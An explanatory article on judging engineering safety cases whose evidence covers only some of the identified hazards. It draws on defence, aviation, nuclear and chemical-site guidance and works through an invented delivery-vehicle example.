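# Judging safety arguments whose evidence covers only some of the identified hazards

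## Safety cases, hazard logs and the gap between claim and evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The organisation that builds or runs the system writes the safety case, and a reviewer, often a regulator, decides whether it is good enough. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) traces the practice to a series of industrial disasters, including the Windscale reactor fire of 1957 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. Safety cases are now common in rail, nuclear power, aviation, medicine and defence, and developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) have begun to publish similar arguments.

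A safety case does not guarantee safety. The British military aircraft Nimrod XV230 had one when it crashed in Afghanistan in 2006. In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Holloway and Knight examined three industrial safety cases. They found faulty reasoning at a frequency they called significant, and the same themes recurred.

A safety case is a partial safety argument if it is meant to show that the whole system is safe, but its evidence covers only some of the hazards its authors listed. This weakness is easy to describe but surprisingly hard to judge.

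### Hazards, risk and the hazard log

A hazard is a condition or event that could lead to harm. A worn brake hose on a van is a hazard even if no one gets hurt. Risk combines how likely a hazard is to cause harm with how severe that harm would be.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), a standard for defence contractors, defines "safe" as free from "unacceptable or intolerable levels of harm". A system that meets this definition can still occasionally injure someone, so the claim that it is safe means little until somebody has set the acceptable level. British practice often uses the test "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, which weighs a risk against the trouble, time and money needed to control it.

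A hazard log records every identified hazard, along with its assessment, controls and status. Under the Ministry of Defence's *SMP11. Hazard Log* (2022), a procedure for defence projects, each entry includes a reference number, a description of the hazard, the severity of the accident it could cause and a predicted probability. It also includes either the action that reduced the risk or the reason for taking none. An entry stays open until someone confirms that all the planned controls are in place. Staff should never delete an entry. A hazard that turns out not to matter stays in the log, closed and marked "out of scope" or "not considered credible", with the justification beside it. A log kept this way is very useful to a reviewer because it preserves every hazard the project ever recorded.

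An open hazard is one whose assessment or control is still incomplete. That is not in itself a sign of bad work, since a control may depend on operating instructions written long after the hazard was identified. It becomes a problem when the system is about to go into use. Under the same procedure, equipment should not become operational while any of its risks lacks a formal ALARP declaration, with only a narrow military exception. Some open hazards are also unclassified, meaning that nobody has assigned them a level of risk, so they could be anything from trivial to the worst on the list.

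### How claims, arguments and evidence fit together

A log full of closed entries does not yet make a case. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Guidance on the Conduct of Hazard Identification* (2010), written for aerodromes and air traffic services, makes this point about evidence in general: someone has to state the claim and then explain how the evidence supports it. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, accordingly divides a case into three parts: a claim about the system, evidence about its design and construction, and an argument that the evidence is enough to establish the claim. ("Assurance case" is the wider term, covering security and other properties as well as safety.)

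The argument usually has several layers. A broad claim at the top rests on narrower claims, which rest on still narrower ones, until each rests directly on evidence such as a test report. Rushby separates the steps that link claims to other claims from the steps that link claims to evidence. The reviewer checks the first kind by asking whether the upper claim would follow if all the lower ones were true, and the second by asking how strongly the evidence justifies believing the claim.

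Many authors draw this structure as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, or GSN. A volunteer working group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club maintains the rules, and SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) is the current reference for this section's purposes. A handful of symbols is enough to read most diagrams:

- A rectangle holds a claim, which GSN calls a goal.
- A parallelogram holds a strategy, the reasoning that links a claim to the claims below it.
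- A circle refers to an item of evidence.
- An oval marked "A" holds an assumption.
- A hollow diamond under a rectangle or parallelogram marks a line of argument that the author has left undeveloped.

In this notation, arrows with solid heads point from a claim down to its support. SCSC stresses that drawing an argument this way does not establish that it is true.

### The argument over all identified hazards

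People who have to show that a system is acceptably safe cannot test for safety directly, so they usually split the claim by hazard. Rushby counts this among the most common ways to structure a safety argument.

Hawkins works through a small safety case for an insulin pump. The top-level claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use. Hawkins defines "adequately safe" to mean that every hazard in the hazard log is as low as reasonably practicable. The log lists three: blood sugar falling too low, blood sugar rising too high, and infection. The top-level claim therefore splits into three claims, one for each hazard, and each needs its own support.

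In general form, let S be the claim that the system is acceptably safe, and let C₁ to Cₙ be the claims that each of the n identified hazards is adequately controlled. The step is then:

C₁ and C₂ and … and Cₙ, together with A, establish S.

A is the assumption that the list is complete. It is easy to overlook, but the safety argument depends heavily on it, because controlling every hazard on a list shows little if the list is incomplete. SCSC's introductory example puts "All credible hazards have been identified" in an assumption oval, which the standard defines as holding an intentionally unsubstantiated statement. Rushby also records completeness as an assumption, but supports it with a description of the hazard analysis and the reasons for believing that its method finds all hazards. Rushby's treatment is better for a reviewer because it provides evidence to inspect.

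Even a complete list of hazards may not be enough. Rushby points out that arguing about each hazard separately treats them as independent and ignores their combinations. Two faults that are each harmless enough alone may be dangerous together, and a claim about each fault won't cover that danger.

A partial safety argument keeps S at the top but has evidence for only some of the claims C₁ to Cₙ.

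### Four gaps between claim and evidence

The developer may have missed a hazard entirely. Neither the log nor the argument will show this, because both start from the list of identified hazards. According to the Civil Aviation Authority, one reason for such omissions is that a search can find only hazards that lie within the description of the system. If the description of a vehicle covers only the vehicle itself, the search will miss a fire in the depot's charging equipment. A reviewer can check how the team searched, for instance whether it included pilots and maintenance engineers, or whether it considered night staffing and periods when equipment is off-line. A thorough search makes a missing hazard less likely but cannot rule one out. According to SCSC, a reviewer needs extensive domain knowledge to know that an argument has left something out.

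A hazard may instead be in the log but still open or unclassified. A reviewer can find this gap by reading the log as well as the argument. SCSC advises checking the log when a case claims that all the hazards in it are closed. Closed entries are also worth checking, because marking a hazard "not considered credible" is a judgement. A reviewer from outside the field can see that someone made that judgement without being able to tell whether it was right.

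Sometimes the developer has assessed a hazard and estimated its risk but offers no evidence that the controls work. In a GSN diagram, this appears as a hollow diamond or as a rectangle with nothing beneath it. SCSC puts the search for unsupported claims early in its review process, among simple checks, some of which software can do. Later, under the heading of coverage, it notes that a conclusion about all hazards has a "potential problem" if the evidence concerns only a subset of the known ones. The word "potential" leaves open how serious the problem is. If an author omits the unsupported claim altogether, the diagram looks tidier and no longer shows the gap, so the reviewer has to compare the claims with the hazard log entry by entry. A reviewer who has only a summary of the case may be unable to do this.

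Finally, the evidence for a hazard may come from narrower conditions than the claim covers. SCSC's examples include using tests of an earlier software version to support a claim about a later one. A careful reader can see the mismatch if the claim and the test report both state their conditions, but not if the report omits a relevant one, such as the road surface in a brake test. Deciding whether the mismatch matters takes engineering knowledge. Brake tests on dry roads, for example, may apply well enough at dusk but very poorly on ice. Conditions also change after approval. The Civil Aviation Authority gives the example of an aerodrome whose traffic grows over the years, so that evidence which once matched the claim may no longer match it, even though the document is unchanged.

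All of this depends on the reviewer finding the argument. SCSC reports that reviewers too often have to do "industrial archaeology" to uncover it.

### The decisions open to a reviewer

A reviewer can accept the case, accept it with limits, return it for more work, or reject it. The Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), the companion to the hazard log procedure, provides for all four options but divides these powers among several people.

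Accepting a safety case allows the system to go into use as the case describes. In the defence procedure, authorising a safety case report signifies that the project has followed due process and addressed all identified risks, and the person who signs takes responsibility for it.

Acceptance with limits allows use under restrictions, such as daylight only or one fixed route. The procedure permits a project to pass a milestone with incomplete information if it attaches such "caveats", but the responsible official has to consider how the people who need to know about the limits will hear of them, who will enforce them, whether they create new hazards, and whether several of them might interact in a way that makes things worse.

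A reviewer who returns the case cannot yet reach a conclusion and wants more evidence or better controls. Saying exactly what is missing helps. SCSC observes that the comment "lack of coverage" is more useful to an author than "insufficient argument".

A reviewer who rejects the case goes further and concludes that it fails to support the proposed use. The Ministry of Defence treats "not safe enough" as a valid result for a safety case and lets the duty holder, the person legally accountable for operating the system safely, decide whether to use it anyway. New evidence against the case can lead to the withdrawal of a system already in service.

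### An invented example: a delivery vehicle with ten hazards

Suppose a company wants to run a delivery vehicle on public roads. The top-level claim in its safety case is that the vehicle is acceptably safe, and its hazard log lists ten hazards. The example and all its figures are invented.

| Hazard | Expected serious injuries per million hours, before controls | Evidence that controls work |
|---|---|---|
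| H1 | 40 | Yes |
| H2 | 25 | Yes |
| H3 | 15 | Yes |
| H4 | 10 | Yes |
| H5 | 2 | None |
| H6 | 2 | None |
| H7 | 1 | None |
| H8 | 1 | None |
| H9 | Unclassified | None |
| H10 | Unclassified | None |

Before controls, the eight estimates add up to 96. H1 to H4 account for 90 of that, and controls cut their total to 1, assuming the evidence is sound and matches the conditions in which the vehicle will run. H5 to H8 account for the other 6, and the company offers no evidence about any controls on them. H9 and H10 have no estimates.

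The acceptance limit of 10 expected serious injuries per million hours applies to the whole vehicle. A separate limit for each hazard would be easier to check but could mislead. The Civil Aviation Authority describes fifty hazards that all lead to the same kind of accident or incident, each improbable enough to be accepted alone. If each has a probability of one in a hundred million per hour, their combined probability is about five in ten million per hour, which falls in a more probable band on the authority's scale and may no longer be acceptable. The authority therefore tells operators to add the probabilities before judging whether the risk is acceptable.

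The example fixes the severity, so every figure counts only serious injuries and the figures are easy to add. Expected numbers of injuries can be added even when the hazards are related, as long as each injury is counted under exactly one hazard. The total could still leave out injuries that require two hazards at once, if the company estimated each row as though the other hazards did not exist.

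Coverage is the share of hazards, or of estimated risk, for which a safety case gives evidence. The company has evidence for 4 of 10 hazards, or 40 per cent, but measured by estimated risk before controls, it has evidence for 90 out of 96, or about 94 per cent. The second figure excludes H9 and H10 because they have no risk estimates.

The company has assessed hazards H5 to H8 but has not supported those assessments with evidence. It has identified H9 and H10 but not classified them. There may also be an eleventh hazard that nobody has thought of. The company asks the reviewer to agree that the vehicle as a whole is acceptably safe. Which of the four decisions does this evidence justify?

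## The view that one unsupported hazard defeats the system-wide claim

On the strictest view, the reviewer should not accept that the delivery vehicle as a whole is acceptably safe. The company claims to control ten hazards but has evidence for only four. Even if those four carry 94 per cent of the estimated risk, the evidence is not enough, because the claim covers all ten.

The most developed form of this view is Assurance 2.0, a method for writing and judging safety cases by Robin Bloomfield, of the safety firm Adelard, and John Rushby, of the research institute SRI International. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022) uses the slogan "simplicity through rigor" for the method. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that strict rules make a case easier to judge because author and reviewer both know what it has to achieve.

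### Why nine out of ten is not enough

The claim that all ten hazards are adequately controlled is a conjunction, a statement whose parts are joined by "and", so an author has to establish every part. Evidence about only nine of the hazards does not establish the claim, even partially.

Rushby (2017), in *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, argues against the weaker claim that good evidence about most hazards "strongly suggests" that the system is safe. If the lower claims only suggest the upper one, the argument must be missing some further claim, *a*, that would complete the proof. An author who knows anything about *a* would be irresponsible to leave it out, and one who knows nothing about it cannot say how much doubt the gap creates. For the vehicle, *a* includes the claims that H5 to H10 are adequately controlled. The company knows about these hazards, since it put them in its own log.

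A claim can be unsupported without being false. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) rate every claim as true, false or unsupported. If any lower claim is unsupported, so is the claim above it. Even if a lower claim is false, they rate the upper claim as unsupported rather than false, because "not B" does not follow from "if A then B" and "not A". In his 2017 paper, Rushby had treated the upper claim as false if even one lower claim was false.

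The later rule suits the vehicle better. Even if tests showed that the controls on H8 do nothing, the vehicle could still be acceptably safe, because H8 adds one expected serious injury per million hours and the limit for the whole vehicle is ten. The harder rule would be right only if the top-level claim were that every hazard in the log is controlled. The later rule justifies returning the company's case, but not calling the vehicle dangerous.

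### Indefeasibility and the yes-or-no test

The rule about conjunctions determines which claims need support, but not how much. Assurance 2.0 takes its standard for how much from epistemology, the study of knowledge. Rushby introduces this standard with an example from Bertrand Russell. Alice looks at a clock that reads two o'clock and concludes that it is two o'clock. She is right, but only by luck, because the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. A safety case reviewer would fault Alice for not considering that the clock might be broken.

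A justification is indefeasible if its authors have answered the credible objections thoroughly enough to be confident that no remaining doubt could change the decision. Other doubts may remain, but once the justification meets this standard, its authors can stop adding evidence and reviewers can stop asking for it.

The main test is soundness, which a case either passes or fails. The structural part of the test requires every branch of the argument to end in evidence, a declared assumption or an openly accepted doubt. The rest requires human reviewers to judge every reasoning step and every piece of evidence acceptable. The vehicle's case fails the structural part because the branches for H5 to H10 end without evidence, a declared assumption or an accepted doubt. The company could relabel the six unsupported claims as assumptions, but reviewers would then have to decide whether those assumptions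 are believable.

While a safety case is still under construction, its authors can set missing parts aside or assume they will turn out well. But Bloomfield and Rushby call missing parts "catastrophic" in a final evaluation, and they insist that assessors may not approve the whole case after checking only a sample of its branches.

Assurance 2.0 is more flexible about the amount of evidence. Rushby would accept fewer or less demanding tests for a less dangerous system, as aviation software standards already do, but he considers it unjustifiable to drop a claim unless the evidence it concerned has been dropped too. It is less settled whether some claims within a single case may have weaker support than others. Rushby doubted it in 2017 because every claim in a conjunction is needed, but the 2024 paper accepts that weaker support might be adequate for less critical claims. On that later view,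 the company could offer less evidence on H8 than on H1, but it would still have to offer some.

### Looking for reasons to doubt the case

Soundness is a "positive" perspective on a case because it concerns how well the evidence and argument support the claim. Numerical confidence is also positive, but Bloomfield and Rushby calculate it only for cases that are already sound. Their "negative" perspective is a deliberate search for gaps and errors. The third perspective concerns residual doubts, which nobody could resolve or the authors chose to leave, and whether their risk is tolerable. The 2024 paper lists four components instead of the 2022 report's three perspectives because it counts soundness and numerical confidence separately.

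Reviewers search for errors by raising defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step of the argument. A reviewer of the vehicle might attach the defeater "No evidence shows that these controls work" to the claim about H5. Under the rules in the 2024 paper, that alone leaves both the claim about H5 and the top-level claim unsupported until someone investigates. The company can refute the defeater, for example with brake tests. If the defeater proves correct, the company must change the argument, and perhaps the vehicle, or openly accept the problem as a residual doubt.

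Bloomfield and Rushby want authors to raise defeaters against their own work, to counter the habit of looking only for confirming evidence. They also want answered defeaters kept on file, so that a later reviewer with the same worry can find the reply. *Defeater Cards* (2026) offers a form for recording defeaters, with fields for the affected claim, the severity of the problem, the reviewers' expertise, the mitigation and the remaining risk.

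### When a doubt may remain

Some doubts can't be eliminated. For example, engineers might design a system to survive two simultaneous faults and have good evidence that two is enough for any expected mission, but a third fault is still possible. Assurance 2.0 lets the people writing the case leave such a doubt in the finished version if they can show that its risk is below a stated threshold. That risk combines the likelihood that they were wrong to set the doubt aside with the worst harm that could follow. Bloomfield and Rushby require these judgements to be made consciously and recorded in the case.

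They sort the risks by severity:

- A significant risk exceeds the threshold by itself. The authors have to remove or reduce it.
- A minor risk is below the threshold, but many of them together might exceed it. In the 2024 paper's words, "10 might be OK, but not 100".
- A group of minor risks is manageable if its number and combined severity stay below the threshold.
- Negligible risks stay below the threshold even when there are many of them.

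Minor risks need counting because they can add up. For example, each cause of a misread scene in a self-driving car's vision system may be very rare, but there can be so many causes that the system misreads scenes quite often.

Bloomfield and Rushby also derive an upper bound on the total doubt:

P(top-level claim is false) ≤ P(deductiveness doubts) + P(evidential doubts) + P(interior doubts)

Deductiveness doubts concern whether the lower claims leave something out, evidential doubts concern the evidence, and interior doubts concern the justification for a reasoning step. If reviewers suspect that a step is wrong, Bloomfield and Rushby do not allow that doubt to remain. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) adds contextual doubts, which concern uncertainties in the system's surroundings that the developer cannot control, and suggests monitoring the system in operation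 as one way to manage them.

The bound can use rough estimates, but it needs one for every term. Among the vehicle's unsupported hazards, the company has estimates only for H5 to H8. If it can back these estimates, say with accident records from similar vehicles, it doesn't need to prove that the controls for those hazards work. H1 to H4 contribute 1 expected serious injury per million hours after controls, and H5 to H8 contribute 6 without any controls, for a total of 7 against a limit of 10. The company could then record the missing evidence about controls as four minor doubts that are manageable together. It can't do this for H9 and H10, because a hazard must be classified before it can count as a residual doubt, and nobody has estimated their risk.

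The Ministry of Defence has a separate process for risks that remain unacceptable after every practicable measure has been taken. Senior officers, the equipment's users and the duty holder discuss the risk, and a written agreement, referenced in the hazard log, sets out when and why people may be exposed to it. The agreement can permit the use of a system that is not safe enough, for instance out of military necessity, but it is not evidence that the system is safe.

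### What "all identified hazards" leaves out

A common way to hide a gap is to claim in one sentence that every hazard has been dealt with and refer the reader elsewhere for the details. Tim Kelly, a safety engineering researcher at the University of York, listed this among seven traps for safety case writers and called it the "Approximation to the Truth". *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), a speech by the judge who led the inquiry into the loss of Nimrod XV230, summarises Kelly's list. In this trap, the safety case contains a diagram with the claim "All identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated" and refers the reader to the hazard log, although the real argument about mitigation is less straightforward.

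In Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby separate what a piece of evidence measures from the useful conclusion an author wants to draw from it. An author needs an argument to get from "entry 7 is marked closed" to "hazard 7 is under control", and a bare reference to the log leaves it out. Sometimes the log contradicts the claim. If the delivery company wrote Kelly's sentence at the top of its diagram, a reviewer who opened the log would find two hazards with no risk level. The Ministry of Defence requires its projects to make the log available to safety auditors, assessors and regulators, so its reviewers can make this check.

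The word "identified" is a problem even when every entry in the log is honestly closed. The sentence would be true of a company that spent one afternoon looking for hazards, found three and dealt with them. The delivery company could make the sentence true more easily if nobody had noticed H9 and H10. A reviewer who checks only the identified hazards therefore gives developers a reason to keep their lists short.

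The strict view therefore includes the completeness of the hazard list among the claims that must all be supported by evidence. Rushby counts the hazard analysis method's track record as part of that evidence. The 2024 paper also requires the argument to consider the hazards "both individually and in combination". Bloomfield and Rushby concede in the 2022 report that nobody can know that a team has found every hazard, so an argument of this kind amounts to knowing of no circumstances in which the system is unsafe.

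### Closing the gap or shrinking the claim

There are two ways to repair an argument with a missing claim a. The author can add a to the argument and support it or, as Rushby points out in a footnote, keep the argument as it is and weaken the conclusion from c to "c or not a", which is logically the same as "if a, then c". For the vehicle, the weaker conclusion would be "If H5 to H10 are adequately controlled, the vehicle is acceptably safe."

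That conditional claim may be true, but it is of little use to a reviewer because nobody has shown that the condition holds. Limits on use can make it hold. For example, a vehicle that never drives on ice needs no evidence about braking on ice. To see how far such limits can go, suppose the six unsupported hazards are the following, which are invented like the rest of the example.

| Hazard | Possible remedy |
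|---|---|
| H5: long stopping distance on ice | Drive only above 3°C and on ice-free roads |
| H6: failure to detect pedestrians in the dark | Drive only in daylight |
| H7: rolling away when parked on a steep street | Use one fixed, flat route |
| H8: children climbing on the parked vehicle | Keep a trained attendant with the vehicle |
| H9: radio interference near the airport | Keep the route away from the airport |
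| H10: battery fire | Test the battery and its controls |

Limits on use deal with five of the six. A battery can catch fire on any route and at any time of day, so the company has to close that gap with evidence. If the limits remove H5 to H9 entirely, the estimated total is 1 for H1 to H4 plus whatever the company can show for H10. The narrowed claim might then read:

"When version 3 of the vehicle is driven on Route A in daylight, on ice-free roads and above 3°C, with a trained attendant, it causes no more than 10 expected serious injuries per million hours. This claim expires on 30 June."

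A reviewer or a police officer could check each condition in the claim. The wording also follows advice from Kelly and John McDermid, another York researcher, which Haddon-Cave reports with approval. They observed that systems normally enter service with limitations. They advised authors to argue that "the risks are controlled" rather than that the system is safe, and to say where more work is needed.

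The attendant in the example is now exposed to injury, so the company has to add a new hazard to its log. The Ministry of Defence warns projects against rushing decisions about limits just because a milestone is near. It also tells them to plan how they will lift the limits later, with reviews and the normal approvals.

Engineers can build some of the enforcement of these limits into the machine. Rushby describes a design called the simplex architecture, in which a sophisticated component normally runs the system while a simple monitor watches a few measurements. If the system nears the edge of its safe range, the monitor hands control to a cruder backup that engineers have verified. The safety case can then rest on the monitor and the backup, with little or no reliance on the sophisticated component. In the delivery vehicle, a monitor could read a thermometer and a light sensor and make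 the vehicle pull over when it gets too cold or too dark. This only works if a safe fallback exists. When ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France flight 447 in 2009, the autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to fly by hand in turbulence and cloud. They stalled the aircraft, and everyone on board died.

#### Limits on duration

Narrowing a claim in time is less straightforward. Rushby uses a simple model of aircraft certification. Let p be the confidence that the system has no critical faults, and let q be the chance of failure on each flight if it does have one. The probability of n flights without failure is then:

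p + (1 − p)(1 − q)ⁿ

As n grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, but the first does not fall. Past flights without failure give some assurance about the second term. According to a worst-case analysis that Rushby cites, if p is above 0.9, the probability of completing n flights without failure stays well above p as long as more than n/10 flights have already taken place without failure. A thousand test flights without failure are therefore enough for roughly ten thousand flights in all, but far too few for the hundred million or more that all aircraft of one type may make.

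The regulator in effect certifies the first few aircraft for the first few months. If the first ten thousand flights pass without failure, they support certifying about a hundred thousand, and so on. Rushby calls this bootstrapping.

The delivery company can't use this argument as it stands, because p has to come from a thorough safety case, and a company with evidence for only four of ten hazards has no basis for setting it at 0.9. A short trial would still expose fewer people to harm, but that isn't evidence that the vehicle is safe during the trial.

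#### Limits on the type of harm

A case can also cover only certain kinds of harm. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan observe that safety cases for the alignment of frontier AI often focus on catastrophic risks. The delivery company could likewise claim only that its vehicle is acceptably safe with respect to fatal collisions.

Leaving minor injuries out of a vehicle's safety case doesn't prevent them, whereas a rule against driving at night does prevent night-time accidents. The narrower claim may still be sound, and useful to a reviewer judging only fatal collisions. But a reviewer deciding whether to allow the vehicle on the road also needs someone to address the other harms, and the claim should list them as exclusions so that nobody assumes the case covers them.

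### How several narrow cases combine

A developer might hope to establish the system-wide claim by combining several narrow cases. How the risks combine depends on how the cases divide the subject.

Suppose one case covers driving by day and another covers driving by night, and each shows no more than 10 expected serious injuries per million hours. The vehicle then meets the limit overall, because the overall rate is an average of the two, weighted by hours driven. Now suppose one case covers collisions and the other covers fires. These rates add up, so two cases that each just meet the limit would allow 20 injuries per million hours. The company has to divide the limit between them in advance, perhaps 8 for collisions and 2 for fires.

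Correct arithmetic is still not enough. In general form, let N₁ to Nₖ be the conclusions of the narrow cases. The step to the system-wide claim S is:

N₁ and N₂ and … and Nₖ, together with B, establish S.

B is the claim that the cases fit together. They must concern the same version of the vehicle, make compatible assumptions, and together cover everything the vehicle will do and every kind of harm that matters. The day case and the night case may both leave out dusk, for instance. B needs support like any other claim, and without it S is unsupported, however good the narrow cases are.

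Interactions between subsystems are easy to miss in this process. The team writing the brakes' safety case may assume that the sensors always detect an obstacle 40 metres away. The sensor team may count detection at 25 metres as a success because it assumes the brakes can stop the vehicle within that distance. Each case is internally consistent, but the vehicle detects the obstacle too late to stop and hits it. The Ministry of Defence asks projects to reconcile subsystem safety cases with the case for the whole system, partly to catch problems at these interfaces and to check the assumptions in one case about another.

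Shared causes are also hard to see from inside a single case. Rushby mentions components that overheat their neighbours or strain their power supply. Suppose the main brake and the emergency brake each fail on one demand in 1,000. If the failures are independent, the brakes fail together on one demand in a million. But if both brakes depend on a power supply that is down on one demand in 10,000, they fail together at least a hundred times as often. Separate cases for the two brakes could each give the correct failure rate and still omit the shared power supply.

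### Would this standard block everything?

The obvious objection is that a reviewer who insists on complete proof will never approve anything, because there is always another test to run or another hazard to imagine.

Rushby accepts that, strictly speaking, every case falls short of certainty because nobody is omniscient. He replies that indefeasibility requires something less than certainty: the authors must put their doubts where a reviewer can examine them, and be confident that the remaining doubts would not change the decision. For instance, doubt about whether the hazard list is complete becomes a question about the evidence for the hazard analysis. Small known doubts can stay in the case once the authors have assessed and recorded their risk.

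This reply works well for the delivery vehicle. The company must support its estimates for H5 to H8, give defensible estimates for H9 and H10 that total no more than 3, and support its claims about completeness and interactions, leaving room within the limit for any risk those add. These requirements are demanding, but a company could meet them without proving that all ten hazards are perfectly controlled. If it can't meet them yet, it can ask for approval of the narrower claim once it has dealt with battery fires.

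The reply is weaker where nobody can estimate the remaining risk. Rushby says that near-complete insight into a system's behaviour is credible only if the system and its surroundings are both highly predictable, as they are for traditional aircraft systems. Regulators enforce some of that predictability. For example, they consider a single adaptive control law for an aircraft too unpredictable, so manufacturers may use as many as 30 separately certified control laws instead. For less predictable systems, Rushby suggests looking for a weaker property that can still be assured, such as one that a monitor can check. The strict standard would block many system-wide claims about these systems, and its supporters would consider that the right result.

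A harder problem for the view is that its yes-or-no test depends on judgements of degree. Bloomfield and Rushby say they ignore residual doubts when they assess soundness because the risk from those doubts is insignificant. For now, they leave both the risks and the threshold for insignificance to "best-efforts expert review", and they admit that the possible consequences of some doubts are very hard to work out. Two reviewers with different thresholds could therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same case, and a developer in a hurry could move an awkward gap into the list of residual doubts and declare the rest sound. A reviewer who uses this standard should read that list, and the reasoning behind each entry, before giving any weight to the verdict.

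## The view that evidence should go to the hazards that carry most of the risk

No developer can study every hazard in the same depth. On the second view, most of the evidence should therefore cover the hazards that could do most of the harm, and a reviewer should not reject a case merely because it gives minor hazards less attention. The delivery company could defend its case this way, because the four hazards its evidence covers account for 90 of the 96 serious injuries per million hours that it expects without controls.

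### Why equal treatment can hide the worst hazards

An engineer who spends a month on one hazard can't spend that month on another. Halving the risk from H1 would prevent 20 serious injuries per million hours, while eliminating H8 would prevent one. If both jobs take the same time, the company should start with H1.

Equal treatment also makes a safety case harder to read. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), and again in a later speech, Haddon-Cave complained that military safety cases give minor hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones and fail to highlight the principal hazards. He thought some of their length was there to justify the consultants' invoices. Hawkins attributes part of it to authors who mix the argument about risk with material about processes and staff competence. He would separate the two, but he still wants one claim for each identified hazard, so a safety case can focus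 on risk without leaving hazards out.

Haddon-Cave also cites Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash. Cullen thought a safety case could describe the operator's methods for examining risks and say where to find the details, without setting out how the operator had examined each risk. This is reasonable advice, but it works only if the details exist and somebody checks them. Otherwise it can lead to the problem Kelly described, in which the author refers the reader to a hazard log that does not support the claim.

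McDermid and Kelly's advice, as Haddon-Cave reports it, is mainly about decisions. For an old system, they consider it counterproductive to reconstruct the safety case that somebody should have written when it was designed. They would rather identify the hazards, examine the existing controls and find where those controls most need improvement. Managers then have to decide which risks to accept and where to spend money, and they should give priority to the most significant risks. In his summary, Haddon-Cave calls this "the real point underlying ALARP".

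Their advice to claim that "the risks are controlled", and to show where action is still needed, fits this view. The delivery company could put H1 to H4 on the first page with their controls, then state plainly that nobody has yet classified H9 and H10. That document would be much better than one with ten equal chapters. It would be a good basis for deciding what to do next, but that is different from showing that the whole vehicle is acceptably safe.

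### How ranking works

Teams commonly rank hazards with a matrix. The rows are bands of severity, such as minor injury, one death or many deaths, and the columns are bands of likelihood. The team puts each hazard in a cell, which determines the hazard's priority.

The bands are so coarse that two hazards in the same cell can differ a hundredfold in expected deaths. Suppose a cell covers accidents that kill 1 to 10 people and happen between once in 1,000 years and once in 100 years. A hazard at the bottom of both bands causes 0.001 expected deaths a year, and one at the top of both causes 0.1. A matrix can also rank hazards in the wrong order. An accident that kills nine people once in 110 years falls in a column for less likely accidents than one that kills one person once in 90 years, although it causes about seven times as many expected deaths.

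The Irish Health and Safety Authority's *Guidance on Safety Report Assessment*, written for its inspectors, deals with some of these problems. The Authority expects operators of hazardous sites to justify their matrix and explain how they chose between accidents in the same cell. It also wants casualty estimates, because calling an accident "catastrophic" does little to explain why an operator selected it over another.

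In Britain, ranking takes place under the legal duty to reduce risks as low as reasonably practicable. HSE's *Safety Report Assessment Guide*, written by the Health and Safety Executive for assessors of sites that store highly flammable liquids, gives figures for the risk of death to a member of the public:

- Above 1 in 10,000 a year, the risk is intolerable.
- Below 1 in a million a year, it is broadly acceptable.
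- Between these levels, the operator has to reduce the risk until further measures are no longer reasonably practicable.

Assessors can judge what is practicable by comparing the cost of saving a life with the value that society places on one. HSE uses £1 million as an example of that value. If a £500,000 barrier prevents 0.1 expected deaths over its lifetime, it costs £5 million per life saved, five times HSE's example value. The assessor must then decide whether that is grossly disproportionate, and HSE says the answer depends on the site and on how many people the worst accident could kill.

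HSE applies the same idea to analysis. An operator whose worst accident would be small can rely largely on recognised codes and good practice, while one whose worst accident could kill many people nearby may have to calculate the risk.

The duty still applies to hazards that rank low. If a £50 bracket would stop the delivery vehicle rolling away when parked, the company should probably fit it even if the vehicle's total risk is already within the limit.

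### How a few cases can stand for many

A chemical site may have thousands of places where something could leak. Britain's major accident hazard regulations, known as COMAH, require operators to identify all the major accidents that could happen, but the regulator, HSE, lets them analyse "a representative and sufficient set".

Suppose six different failures would release flammable liquid at a similar rate and cause similar fires. The operator has to describe the consequences of only one, but must still evaluate the likelihood of the other five. If the failures have frequencies f₁ to f₆, and none of them would kill more than D people, then:

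expected deaths per year from the group ≤ (f₁ + f₂ + … + f₆) × D

So the chosen accident represents the consequences of the others but not their frequencies. An operator who counted only f₁ could understate the risk by a factor of six.

HSE wants the subset of accidents to include those that dominate the risk and to span the full range of severity. An operator may leave out small leaks, such as those from holes under 10 millimetres wide, after showing that they endanger nobody on or off the site. Rarity alone is not enough reason to leave out the sudden rupture of a storage vessel. HSA adds that the conclusions and safety measures for the subset must also apply to the full set, and that a report without the worst cases fails HSA's criterion.

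Petroleum regulators take a similar approach offshore. According to WorkSafe Western Australia's *Hazard identification* (2024), a guide for petroleum and geothermal operators, the safety assessment mainly aims to identify and control major accident events. The operator must still identify, assess and document every known hazard to workers' health and safety.

#### Bounding faults

Nuclear designers often analyse a bounding fault, which is at least as severe as every other fault in its group. If the safety systems can cope with it, they can cope with the rest. ONR, the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation, explains in its guide to design basis analysis that the most onerous faults typically set the requirements for these systems. (The design basis is the range of faults that a plant's safety systems must be able to handle.)

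The analysts make deliberately pessimistic assumptions. They generally assume that the exposed person stays at the point of greatest dose for as long as possible, and they give credit for emergency measures only if those are highly likely to happen. How the faults are grouped also matters, because the fault that produces the highest pressure may not produce the highest temperature, in which case the designers need a bounding fault for each.

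In *Geological Disposal GOSA Volume 3 Accident Safety Assessment*, the UK's Nuclear Decommissioning Authority followed the usual order of work for a planned underground store for radioactive waste. It first searched systematically for hazards, and only then grouped the resulting faults into a representative set.

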